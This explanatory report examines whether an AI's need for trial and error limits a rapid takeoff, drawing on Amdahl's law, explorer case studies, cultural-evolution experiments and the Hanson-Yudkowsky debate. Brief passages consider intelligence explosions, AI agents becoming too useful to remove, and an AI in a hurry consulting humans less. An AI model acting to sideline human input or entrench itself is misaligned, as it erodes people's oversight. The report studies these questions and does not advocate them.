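# Whether cultural evolution and the need for trial and error slow an AI system's gains in capability

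## The argument and the terms it uses

Cultural evolution is the process by which a population's knowledge and habits change as people copy one another, alter what they copy and pass some of the changes on. Over many generations it produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique beyond what any one person could invent alone. Several writers argue that because humans became powerful through a long history of trial and error, an AI system would also need time and trials to gain capabilities that nobody has yet. They conclude that it could not go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in days or weeks. Others reply that an AI can copy what humans already know, run trials faster than humans can, and learn more from each one.

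The answer affects how much warning people would get. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that compares rival uses of the term, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a slow rise in capability would give governments time to react and let people test increasingly powerful systems. A rise over a few days would leave very little time for either.

### Learning, copying and take-off

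Social learning is learning by copying others or being taught by them. Individual learning is learning from one's own trials and reasoning. A trial is an attempt whose result the learner observes and can use to change the next one.

Numerals show how much depends on the copying. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that carries the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on human culture over to AI, points out that the West kept Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although they have no zero and make arithmetic laborious. The Hindu-Arabic system came in from outside, through Latin translations of Arabic mathematical texts in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Small children now pick up what a great many generations of intelligent Europeans never invented. (The example proves less about speed. The essay puts the slow spread of the new numerals down to cultural resistance and poor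 communication, which have nothing to do with how many trials the invention took.)

The same essay compares the two ways of learning to gears. Copying is the faster gear, and it roughly corresponds to pre-training, in which developers fit a language model to an enormous body of human text. Once a learner has nothing left to copy, it drops back to the slower gear, trial and error.

Writers on AI use "take-off" to mean a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard take-off takes hours, days or weeks, and a soft one takes years or decades. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, also counts a rise over months as hard, while Bostrom has a separate "moderate" class for months or years. The LessWrong entry gives two reasons why a take-off might be soft. The learning algorithm might demand too much of the hardware, or the AI might rely on feedback from the real world, which arrives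 only in real time. This report concerns the second reason.

The idea of a hard take-off goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that such a loop should either stall quickly or accelerate explosively. He thought a gentle rise on a human timescale was unlikely because it would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader objected in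 the comments that an AI with access to the internet would find only existing knowledge there. It could draw up many hypotheses but would still have to test them, and the reader gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example of such a test.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reader's objection becomes an argument with five steps.

1. Humans owe their power to cumulative culture more than to the cleverness of individuals.
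2. Cumulative culture grows when people run trials and others copy the successes.
3. Trials take time, because someone has to wait for the result.
4. A capability that humans lack requires knowledge that nobody yet has, so an AI cannot get it by copying.
5. Therefore the rate at which an AI can run trials limits the rate at which it gains such capabilities.

The argument's defenders rely on different steps. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length from June 2008. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he attributes the human advantage over chimpanzees to insights that people accumulated through culture. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) applied the research on cumulative culture to superintelligent machines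 in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that an AI can become good at most things only by practising them in the real world.

The argument has two weak points. One is that it generalizes from humans to every possible learner. We know from history how humans got their knowledge, but not whether some other learner could have got it from far fewer trials. *Limits to Learning* tries to close this gap with scaling laws, the empirical formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. With a fixed amount of data, each increase in model size improves performance less, and the essay infers that data limits intelligence in any machine or brain. But performance does still improve, and the laws describe how present models learn, so they do not settle how well a different design might use the same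 data.

The essay adds a thought experiment in which you choose between having every research paper of the next fifty years today and having an IQ of 200, or even 400. Most people would probably take the papers. But the papers contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their experimental results, so the choice does not isolate what the experiments contributed.

The other weak point is the phrase "knowledge that nobody yet has" in step 4. It covers both facts that no one has discovered and facts that different people know but no one has put together. Only the undiscovered facts clearly require new trials. *Limits to Learning* describes Einstein's theories as a recombination of ideas already in circulation, including Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemannian geometry and the result of the Michelson-Morley experiment. The example shows how much Einstein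 owed to his culture, as the essay intends, but it equally shows that a learner who has copied enough can sometimes produce something new by thinking about it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who use the argument often slide between three claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for the others.

The most general claim is that intelligence alone gives little power. In an exchange below *Limits to Learning*, its author says that a child who grew up without human company would not invent numerals, language or even a hand axe, whatever the child's IQ. That example concerns a mind without culture, but developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of it, and Levy concedes that nothing in principle stops AIs from acquiring culture. Even if the claim is true of humans, it may be little evidence of how fast such a system would improve.

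A narrower claim is that nobody can get certain kinds of knowledge without trials. Hardly anyone disputes this. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of superintelligent AI, grant on the page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* in the book's online supplement that even a civilization of extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for experimental results. The two sides disagree about how much of the knowledge that matters requires trials.

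To count against Good and Yudkowsky, the argument also needs the claim that trials limit the speed of progress enough to exclude a hard take-off. The five steps above do not establish this, because they leave the size of the limit unknown. A limit that allowed a century's progress in two weeks would still satisfy step 5. Anyone who wants to exclude a hard take-off has to say how many trials the new capabilities require and how long those trials take.

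### How waiting limits speed

Some simple algebra shows what the numbers would have to be. Take a project that now lasts one unit of time. Let w be the share of it that people spend waiting for trials to finish, so that thinking takes up the remaining 1 − w, and assume that the two never overlap. If an AI thinks s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project lasts w + (1 − w)/s. The gain in speed is therefore

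speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

As s grows without limit, the thinking time approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/w. This relation is known as Amdahl's law, which programmers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it.

If Anyone Builds It illustrates the point with a three-hour shopping trip, made up of two hours riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times faster. In the formula, travel represents thinking and the hour in the shop represents waiting, so w is one third.

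| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling (1/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One third | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

These ceilings are low for a hard take-off. To fit ten years of ordinary progress into one month, an AI would need a 120-fold speed-up, which is impossible if waiting makes up more than 1/120 of the work, or about 0.8 per cent. Fitting the same progress into one week would require a share below 0.2 per cent, and few laboratory sciences come anywhere near that.

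The calculation so far assumes that the waiting time is fixed, which a sceptic about the speed limit will not accept. If an AI can cut the waiting by a factor k, by running fewer trials, shorter trials or more trials at once, the ceiling rises from 1/w to k/w. For a project that is half waiting, the ceiling is then 2k. Fitting ten years of such a project into a month would require k to be at least 60, and rather more unless thinking took no time. Much of the disagreement about AI and trial and error is in effect about the size of k, which nobody can determine for all fields at once by reasoning alone.

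A limit on how fast an AI improves also does not limit the level it finally reaches. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses recursive self-improvement when every round takes some minimum time. Only finitely many rounds then fit into any given period, so capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because the gain per round can increase even when rounds are slow. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level, so a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If a round took three months, the system would reach 1,806 in a year, with nearly all of the rise in the last quarter. Ord presents this as mathematics, not as a forecast, and stresses that researchers have no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

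Not all defenders of the argument find it reassuring. Reed expects superintelligence later than others predict but does not call it impossible. *Limits to Learning* describes the main danger as a slow take-off in which groups of AI agents run part of the economy, accumulate their own culture and become too useful for people to remove.

### Four questions for every case

Since k and w differ so much between fields, the argument needs testing case by case. Four questions make the cases comparable.

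1. What did the learner have to find by trial?
2. How much could it copy?
3. How long does a trial take, and how many can run at once?
4. How many trials does better thinking save?

A learner doesn't need to rediscover what it can copy, and an AI system has a very large stock of human knowledge to copy from. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues describe large models as a technology that, like writing, print and internet search, lets people use information other humans have accumulated. But no body of text contains tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot.

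The length of a trial matters less when many can run in parallel. A hundred one-week experiments take one week in a hundred laboratories if none depends on another's result. If each design depends on the previous result, they take a hundred weeks, or nearly two years, no matter how many laboratories are available. Serial time is the waiting time that running more trials in parallel cannot shorten. A simulator, a program that returns the result of a trial without performing it in the world, can shorten serial time if its results are accurate.

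*If Anyone Builds It* has the most detailed list of ways thinking can reduce the number of trials needed. A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or may think of a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, rough tests in parallel instead of one slow, careful test. It can combine several experiments and untangle the data afterwards, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. Sometimes it can skip the test by designing a device that works whichever way the answer turns out. Human engineers already adjust their methods to how difficult a trial is. Software developers release unfinished programs and repair them as they break, because changes are easy to make, while the builders of a space probe spend a long time getting it right and fit in as many experiments as they can.

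The page's historical examples are weaker evidence for large time savings than its list suggests. Careful physicists could accept Einstein's general relativity before the eclipse observations of 1919 because it correctly accounted for the motion of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory had got wrong. But they could do so only because earlier astronomers had already observed that motion. The page also cites the Human Genome Project as an example of people who kept working to remove their own bottlenecks. The project finished two years early on a fifteen-year plan and did most of its mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Over its whole length it ran about 1.15 times faster than planned, which is far short of 60 times. This figure doesn't set an upper limit for an AI, because the researchers were human and the planners may have counted on some improvement in methods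 from the start.

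## Explorers who died where local people lived

The usual evidence that humans owe their power more to culture than to intelligence comes from explorers who starved where local people had plenty to eat. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat these disasters as natural experiments. Intelligent, motivated adults lose their supplies in a place where the local population does well, and have to work out for themselves how to live there. If intelligence were enough, they should succeed, but they typically die or suffer terribly, and those who survive often do so because local people took them in. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, lists what such parties could not do: hunt successfully, find water, avoid danger, or make fire, tools, shelter and boats.

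### King William Island

Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the northern coast of North America. He knew the Arctic well. Boyd and colleagues call his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. In 1846 the ice closed around the ships at King William Island and held them through two winters. When food ran short, the men left the ships and tried to escape on foot. Boyd reports in *Culture* that all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy.

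The island lies in the middle of the territory of the Netsilik, an Inuit people who have lived there for almost a thousand years. The name of its main harbour means "lots of fat", but getting that fat takes a great deal of knowledge. Winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C, so a hunter needs a tailored parka and several layers of footwear. The best skins come from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness. Someone has to scrape, stretch, moisten and restretch the skins, then sew them with sinew thread through needle holes narrower than the thread. A snow house needs a long entrance tunnel below floor level to hold its warmth. With no trees for fuel, the Netsilik and their neighbours burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks.

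To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and probed its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole again, left a bit of down over the opening, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He could not have waited that long in poor boots, however good his harpoon. Each skill is of little use without the others, so they are hard to discover one at a time.

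The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. According to Boyd and colleagues, he went to the Netsilik for help, and they taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. Franklin's men had no such teachers and did not learn these skills in their two winters there. Amundsen's expedition survived and became the first to travel the whole Northwest Passage.

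But the two expeditions also differed in other ways, some of which could explain part of the result. Scurvy is the least serious problem for the comparison, because it comes from a lack of vitamin C, and men who could hunt fresh food as the Netsilik did would probably have escaped it. Lead is a bigger problem. Boyd and colleagues mention that lead from the tinned food may have made things worse, and lead harms the mind as well as the body. If it dulled the men's judgement, their failure would be weak evidence of what healthy people can work out. The expeditions also differed in size. Amundsen had only six companions, and Central Inuit groups were small too. Even with all the Netsilik skills, 129 men in one camp might have run out of seals.

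Boyd and colleagues also stress that the crews had two years to use their intelligence. But for much of that time they lived on the ships' stores and had little need to practise hunting. The seasons also limited their trials. Caribou skins are at their best in autumn, the Inuit speared Arctic char in high summer, and they hunted seals at the breathing holes in winter. Anyone who spoiled his skins one autumn had to wait until the next for another good batch, and the crews had only two autumns, however clever they were. This is serial time in the sense of the previous section. It makes the case weaker evidence about intelligence, though still fairly good evidence that having to wait between trials slows learning.

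An American party met a similar fate without the cold, the tins or the crowd. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama against the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, hooks and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They made themselves ill by eating toxic plants and animals, among them a poisonous toad. Six died of starvation or poisoning, and the rest lived mostly on palm nuts until a British survey party arrived with Cuna guides. These men did run trials, and the trials hurt them. (All such cases come from lists of disasters, of course. A party that found enough to eat would have come home and been of no use as an example, so nobody can calculate from them how often stranded people fail.)

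### One missing step

The Burke and Wills expedition, which set out to cross Australia, failed even though its members did copy the local people. Levy relates that in 1861 Aboriginal people gave some of them cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers regarded these people as inferiors and did not want to depend on them, so they refused further help and gathered nardoo themselves. They ground it to powder and mixed it with water, as they had seen others do, but missed that the Aboriginal cooks roasted the seed cases before grinding them. The unroasted nardoo satisfied the explorers' hunger but deprived them of vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths.

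Someone who learns a recipe by watching can easily miss a step. If the recipe has ten steps and the observer has a 95 per cent chance of picking up each one, he gets the whole recipe only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). This is why writers on cultural evolution care so much about copying fidelity, the chance that a skill passes intact from one learner to the next.

Trial and error would not easily have corrected the mistake. A man who ate the badly prepared cake felt full at once. The deficiency came later, when he was already weak from hunger and travel and could blame his symptoms on those. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, studied a milder form of the problem in the laboratory. Participants in simulated hunts could improve a virtual arrowhead by changing it themselves or by copying other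 people. In some versions, designs close to the best one also did well, so a person could improve step by step. In others, a near miss gave no useful feedback, and copying became much more valuable. Learning to prepare nardoo by trial and error was harder than either version, because the first feedback from a badly prepared cake was favourable.

It is uncertain how much the nardoo contributed to the deaths, and Levy claims only that it hastened them. The explorers' pride was also much to blame, since anyone willing to ask could have learned about the roasting in an afternoon. The case is therefore better evidence for the danger of copying half a procedure than for the weakness of human reasoning. It does show that the explorers did not deduce a step whose purpose they couldn't see. The cooks could not have explained that step in terms of vitamins either, since nobody knew of vitamins in 1861.

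Other food customs work the same way. In traditional recipes from the Americas, cooks add wood ash to maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, which protects people who live on maize from the disease pellagra. Cooks told interviewers that adding ash was just their custom.

### Copying without understanding

If nobody knows which steps matter, the safest policy is to copy all of them, and children seem inclined to do so. Levy describes a 1993 experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello in which an adult used a rake to pull in out-of-reach sweets. The adult held the rake with its tines down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees that watched this turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better. Children tended to copy the inefficient method. Levy concludes that the chimpanzees showed more intelligence in an important respect, and that humans evolved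 to imitate because imitation brought more benefit than thinking for oneself.

The children lost some sweets by this habit, but the same habit would have preserved the roasting step in preparing nardoo. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that adults in laboratory experiments copy less than they should for the best result. So the disposition Levy relies on probably varies in strength with age and task.

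Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* builds a general theory of human success on cases like these. Clarke and Heyes (2017), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of the book, are sympathetic to its general view that the products of cumulative culture, rather than individual intelligence, let humans live in so many habitats. They explain that the theory is surprising because it treats culture as an unintended consequence of contact between minds that learn from each other but are not especially clever. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, extend this to modern invention and write of a "myth of the heroic brain". They point out that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and infer that the elements were already in circulation for someone to combine.

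The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger part. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans overcome the defences of plants and animals by reasoning out weapons, traps and other devices. Boyd and colleagues quote a passage in which he says individuals design, test and adjust such devices within their own lifetimes. The two positions partly overlap. Pinker also says that humans depend on one another and use language to share what they know, and Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. They disagree about whether one person could design something like the Netsilik way of life, or whether it takes generations of small changes that nobody fully understands.

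Researchers in Lille tried to settle part of this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle lowered its moment of inertia, so it spun up more easily, and a centre of mass in the right starting position gave it a better initial push. Seventy students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. After the trials, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

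On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap in four handovers. Yet average scores on the test of understanding did not improve, at 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, the students could also hand on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 people who received a theory, only six got one that covered both the moment of inertia and the centre of mass. Those who received a theory about only one of the two understood that one better and the other worse, apparently because the theory led them to try mostly settings that fitted it.

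The result went against the work of two French psychologists, Osiurak and Reynaud. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), they argue that technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, is the main driver of cumulative technology. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that their group in Lyon found a possible flaw in the Lille test. Each question offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Someone who expected the three answers to come up equally often would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points, however well they understood the wheel. The group rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their version, participants' understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

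Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people, and wheel speed rose again. Scores on the ten-pair test rose slightly but did not correlate with the speed of people's wheels. People's written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories correlated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was a poor match for the task, because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. All three experiments support gradual improvement through copying, but the claim that understanding stays flat depends on a test that two later groups have criticized for different reasons.

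Derex and Boyd, two members of the Lille team, write in a reply to Osiurak and Reynaud that they never denied reasoning a role in cumulative culture. They object that people without special abilities for learning from others would have to spend a great deal of time and energy to acquire each skill. Copying may also involve reasoning. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a brain-imaging study, reports that watching a toolmaker engages the brain network that people use for technical reasoning.

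Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. Researchers interviewed skilled bow makers among the Hadza, foragers who rely on bows for their living, and compared their answers with engineering tests. The makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older makers did not know significantly more than younger ones about why bows work as they do. Making a good bow evidently requires some understanding, but less than an engineer would need to design one from scratch.

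Understanding is still useful to a learner who has it. The students in a Lille chain needed 25 trials between them to get near the best wheel. A program that calculates how weighted wheels roll could compare thousands of settings before anyone released the first wheel. It might then need only two or three trials, which would still be necessary because a description leaves things out. Groups in Gothenburg and Lyon later built the apparatus to the Lille specifications, except that the Lyon group used a steel axle instead of a wooden one, yet the best possible speed was 154 metres an hour in Lille, 210 in Gothenburg and 230 in Lyon. If humans have advanced mostly by keeping improvements they did not understand, their slow progress may be a sign of how much trial and error a better understanding could save.

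### Levy's "Martian model"

Levy concludes from the human evidence that a machine that surpasses humans in intelligence will not have acquired what made them successful. He thinks human problem-solving without culture is not much more impressive than that of a gorilla or a baboon. He believes the opposing view, which he calls the Martian model, feels obvious but is false. The name comes from the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by reasoning scientifically about one problem after another. According to this model, humans spread across the Earth because they could do the same wherever they went, so a more intelligent machine would have more of what gave humans their power.

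He admits that this leaves a gap, because a competitor can win by different means, as humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly. He therefore considers how AIs might get ahead on intelligence alone.

AI systems might reason better than people do. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and a designer could leave that bias out. Levy answers that no amount of computing removes the need for shortcuts. Choosing a restaurant involves an unlimited number of considerations, such as the price, the weather and the distance to the next destination, so any reasoner has to stop somewhere. Some biases are also useful in a group. When a scientist who is too fond of his own hypothesis defends it against a rival's attacks, the two of them test it harder than either would alone.

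A fast-changing world might also favour intelligence over culture. Levy cites Richerson and Boyd's finding that evolution favours heavy reliance on imitation only when conditions change moderately. Genes can carry the solutions if conditions are very stable, and old solutions stop working if conditions are very unstable. Levy replies that the mass media and the internet now spread new solutions quickly enough for copying to keep up.

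The most important possibility for present systems is that AIs might absorb human culture from books, journals, newspapers and novels, and also be more intelligent than humans. Levy grants that such AIs would surpass humans if the world stopped changing. He thinks this unlikely because AIs would make the world change faster, and the culture they had absorbed would go out of date. That answer works only if AIs absorb culture once and then fall behind. In an endnote, he considers AIs that keep up with every human innovation and concedes that they would have greater intellectual mastery than humans. He regards them as no threat because they would still need flourishing humans to supply them with new culture.

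Levy goes further and accepts that AIs could have a culture of their own, with a "cultural ratchet" in which they accumulate innovations and use them to design better successors. They might adjust the dispositions that determine which innovations a population adopts. They might also try out cultural variants in evolutionary models, which would make testing far quicker. Levy expects a rapid increase in capacities if this happens. He says that nobody has much idea how to improve the process by which culture accumulates, but he thinks that intelligence and experiment could overcome this obstacle. His paper is therefore poor support for anyone who wants to exclude a hard take-off, because he denies that intelligence would be enough without culture but describes how machines could have both.

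Levy is optimistic because he thinks such AIs would value human diversity. He argues that groups reason better when their members disagree, and that a group whose members all think alike drifts towards more extreme versions of what it already believed. AIs would therefore have reason to keep humans flourishing, and humans could avoid falling too far behind by copying the AIs' innovations.

One objection is that AIs that want disagreement could produce it among themselves, by training different systems on different material. Levy replies that using existing diversity may be more efficient than simulating it, but he doesn't estimate the resources either would take. Another objection is that, by Amdahl's law, waiting for human comments would hold back a fast-thinking AI more than a slow one, which gives an AI in a hurry a reason to consult humans less. Levy doesn't call any of this decisive.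 He accepts that superintelligence might need no cultural support, that AIs might learn to simulate diversity, and that the question needs detailed modelling.

### Explorers who have read the instructions

Franklin's ships carried an extensive library, but it did not save anyone, presumably because little in it came from the Netsilik. If a language model is trained on a large part of what people have published, its training data very likely includes descriptions of Inuit clothing, snow houses and seal hunting, and of how to prepare nardoo. In this respect the model resembles Amundsen more than Franklin, although Amundsen's teachers could also watch him sew and correct him. Boyd and colleagues say they had to omit most of the details needed to make and use the tools they describe. Levy adds that if know-how cannot be reduced to facts, an AI would need a suitable body to acquire it. Still,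 the explorers' main handicap was that they had not learned from the people who had the relevant knowledge, and an AI doesn't share that handicap for anything already in print.

The expeditions are also poor evidence of how much greater intelligence would help, because the groups did not differ in intelligence. Franklin's officers, Amundsen's crew and the Netsilik were all human, and Boyd and colleagues themselves insist that the sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit. The comparison isolates the effect of local knowledge at a human level of ability, but it cannot show how a much better reasoner would have fared without that knowledge.

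One recent result suggests that the value of copying depends on the learner. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* concludes that social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of moderate capacity relative to the demands they face. Agents with too little information give off no cues worth copying, and agents with a great deal have little need to copy. The paper acknowledges that humans are both very clever and very dependent on teaching, and suggests that this may be because they keep changing their environment. An AI that takes on ever harder problems could be in the same position, so the result does not show that a superintelligent system would outgrow culture, but it is evidence against assuming that every mind needs culture as humans do.

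The first people who moved north are a better comparison for capabilities that nobody has yet, because they had no Netsilik to learn from. According to Boyd and colleagues, humans reached the latitude of Moscow 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean 30,000 years ago. They worked out how to live there without local teachers, but the move took roughly 10,000 years, or about 400 generations.

That figure doesn't show how long the problem had to take, because the pioneers were not running a research project, and many of them presumably had no wish to go further north. They had no writing, so each improvement survived only if someone learned it in person. Many bands hunted at once, so they could run trials in parallel, but a band that found a better boot had no quick way of telling the others. An AI could remove most of these delays by recording every trial and sharing the result immediately. It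 would still have to wait for autumn skins unless it knew enough about fur to choose another material, and for an Arctic winter unless it could test a parka without one.

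## How humans outstripped chimpanzees

The people who moved into the Arctic had human brains and lived among other humans, so their case doesn't show how much each contributed. Writers on AI therefore look further back, to the few million years in which the human line became far more capable than its nearest relatives. Yudkowsky treats that rise as a precedent for a hard take-off, while his critics treat it as evidence that power comes from accumulated knowledge, or as an accident of evolution that AI developers will not repeat.

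### Dates and sizes

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. For more than half the time since then, our ancestors' brains stayed close to the size of a chimpanzee's, about 400 cubic centimetres. Most of the growth came in the last two million years or so, and the average today is about 1,350 cubic centimetres. The oldest known skulls with largely modern faces are about 300,000 years old. Brain size alone cannot explain our success, because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out some 40,000 years ago.

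The human population and its wealth grew much later than human brains did. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson divides the human past into three periods of roughly steady growth. He warns that the estimates become more speculative the further back they go.

| Way of life | Began | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 2 million years ago | Population, from about 10,000 to 4 million | About 250,000 years |
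| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | Farming population and economic output | About 900 years |
| Industry | A few centuries ago | World economic output | About 15 years |

If modern humans are 300,000 years old, they lived without farming for about 97 per cent of that time. By the end of it they had been capable enough to reach every continent except Antarctica, but there were only about four million of them. Their rise was slow when measured in human generations, though it looks sudden next to the pace of evolution. At 25 years each, about 11,600 generations passed between the first modern skulls and the first farms.

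### A small change in the brain

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's capabilities.) Yudkowsky argues that cats' brains have had little lasting effect on the world because what a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies. For most of the history of life, he writes, improvements accumulated only through natural selection, which needed millions of years to produce a new and complex design. Humans, by contrast, pass on what they learn and can design an enormous range of things. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who designs a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon.

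Yudkowsky argues that the brain change that let humans outstrip chimpanzees must have been small. In the 2011 debate he said the two lineages split five million years ago, which left evolution too little time to build major new machinery. He added that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, though some of ours are larger, yet no chimpanzee contributes to any branch of science. He infers that a mind can have nearly all the parts it needs and still have almost none of the ability they produce together. An AI project might then add the last part and leave its rivals behind, as our ancestors did.

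In 2008 he responded to the objection that intelligence might become ever harder to improve. He argued that selection pressure on the human lineage had been roughly constant, and that later improvements did not seem to need exponentially more time than earlier ones. This is difficult to check because fossil skulls show how large a brain was but not how capable its owner was. Brain volume could have increased steadily while gains in ability grew, stayed the same or shrank.

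*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen an intelligent creature. The Skeptic cannot see how brains could design anything quickly, because he thinks it takes millions of real-world tests to learn whether a mutation helps. The Believer answers that a brain can look at a few cases and infer how others would turn out, which the Skeptic dismisses as clairvoyance. The Skeptic is wrong, as anyone would have been who assumed that all learners need as many trials as evolution does. Yudkowsky accepts that the dialogue alone proves nothing about AI. But brains have needed far fewer trials than evolution, which weakens any inference from human trial and error to every possible mind.

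The brain may account for only part of that saving. The programmer with a free afternoon has a programming language, known methods and several centuries of mathematics. Someone with much the same brain 100,000 years ago had none of these and could not have designed the machine in a lifetime.

### Hanson's answer

Hanson thinks culture explains humans' rise without any large advance in brain design. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that language made human culture more precise and easier to carry from place to place, while free hands and a wide range gave our ancestors more uses for it. He adds that a species with a little culture gets only minor benefits from it, and that the large benefits come once the species has enough of the supporting abilities.

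This also explains why one species took nearly all the gains, since chimpanzees could neither copy the new way of life nor trade much with those who had it. When farming arrived, the first farmers' neighbours could copy it. In the 2011 debate, Hanson estimated that about half of farming's spread came from the first farmers expanding and half from locals imitating and intermarrying with them. He expects rival AI teams to resemble those neighbours, because ideas leak between firms through conferences and employees who change jobs. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects of the time used very little of one another's work and looked more like separate species.

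Yudkowsky's other reply concerned apes raised among humans. Kanzi (a bonobo, although Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) learned a remarkable amount as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but he still did not become a scientist. Hanson answered that most animals, however clever, will not take instructions, and that willing chimpanzees could do plenty of jobs. Unwillingness may explain why chimpanzees are not employed, but it does not explain why Kanzi, who worked with researchers for years, got no further.

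Access to human culture was evidently not enough for him, so some difference in the brain must matter. That difference may be chiefly in the ability to learn from others. Psychologists found that chimpanzees performed fairly similarly to small children on memory and simple problems with objects, but were much worse at learning by imitation. If social learning is the main difference, Yudkowsky is right that a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences, and Hanson is right that most of them came through culture.

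Hanson also claims that any mind is powerful because of the vast number of particular things in it. He compares a mind to New York, which is productive for the same reason. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. As evidence he cites the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify its own rules. Its progress slowed and stopped, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then began Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts that his staff entered mostly by hand. Yudkowsky objected that by 2011 Cyc had had many years to take off and had not done so. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough.

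Later events did not clearly favour either man. Language models became capable by absorbing a huge amount of content, which fits Hanson's view of minds. But a general learning method extracted that content from text, without people entering it by hand. This is closer to the picture Yudkowsky gave in 2011 of an AI that reads the internet and quickly takes in whatever it can use.

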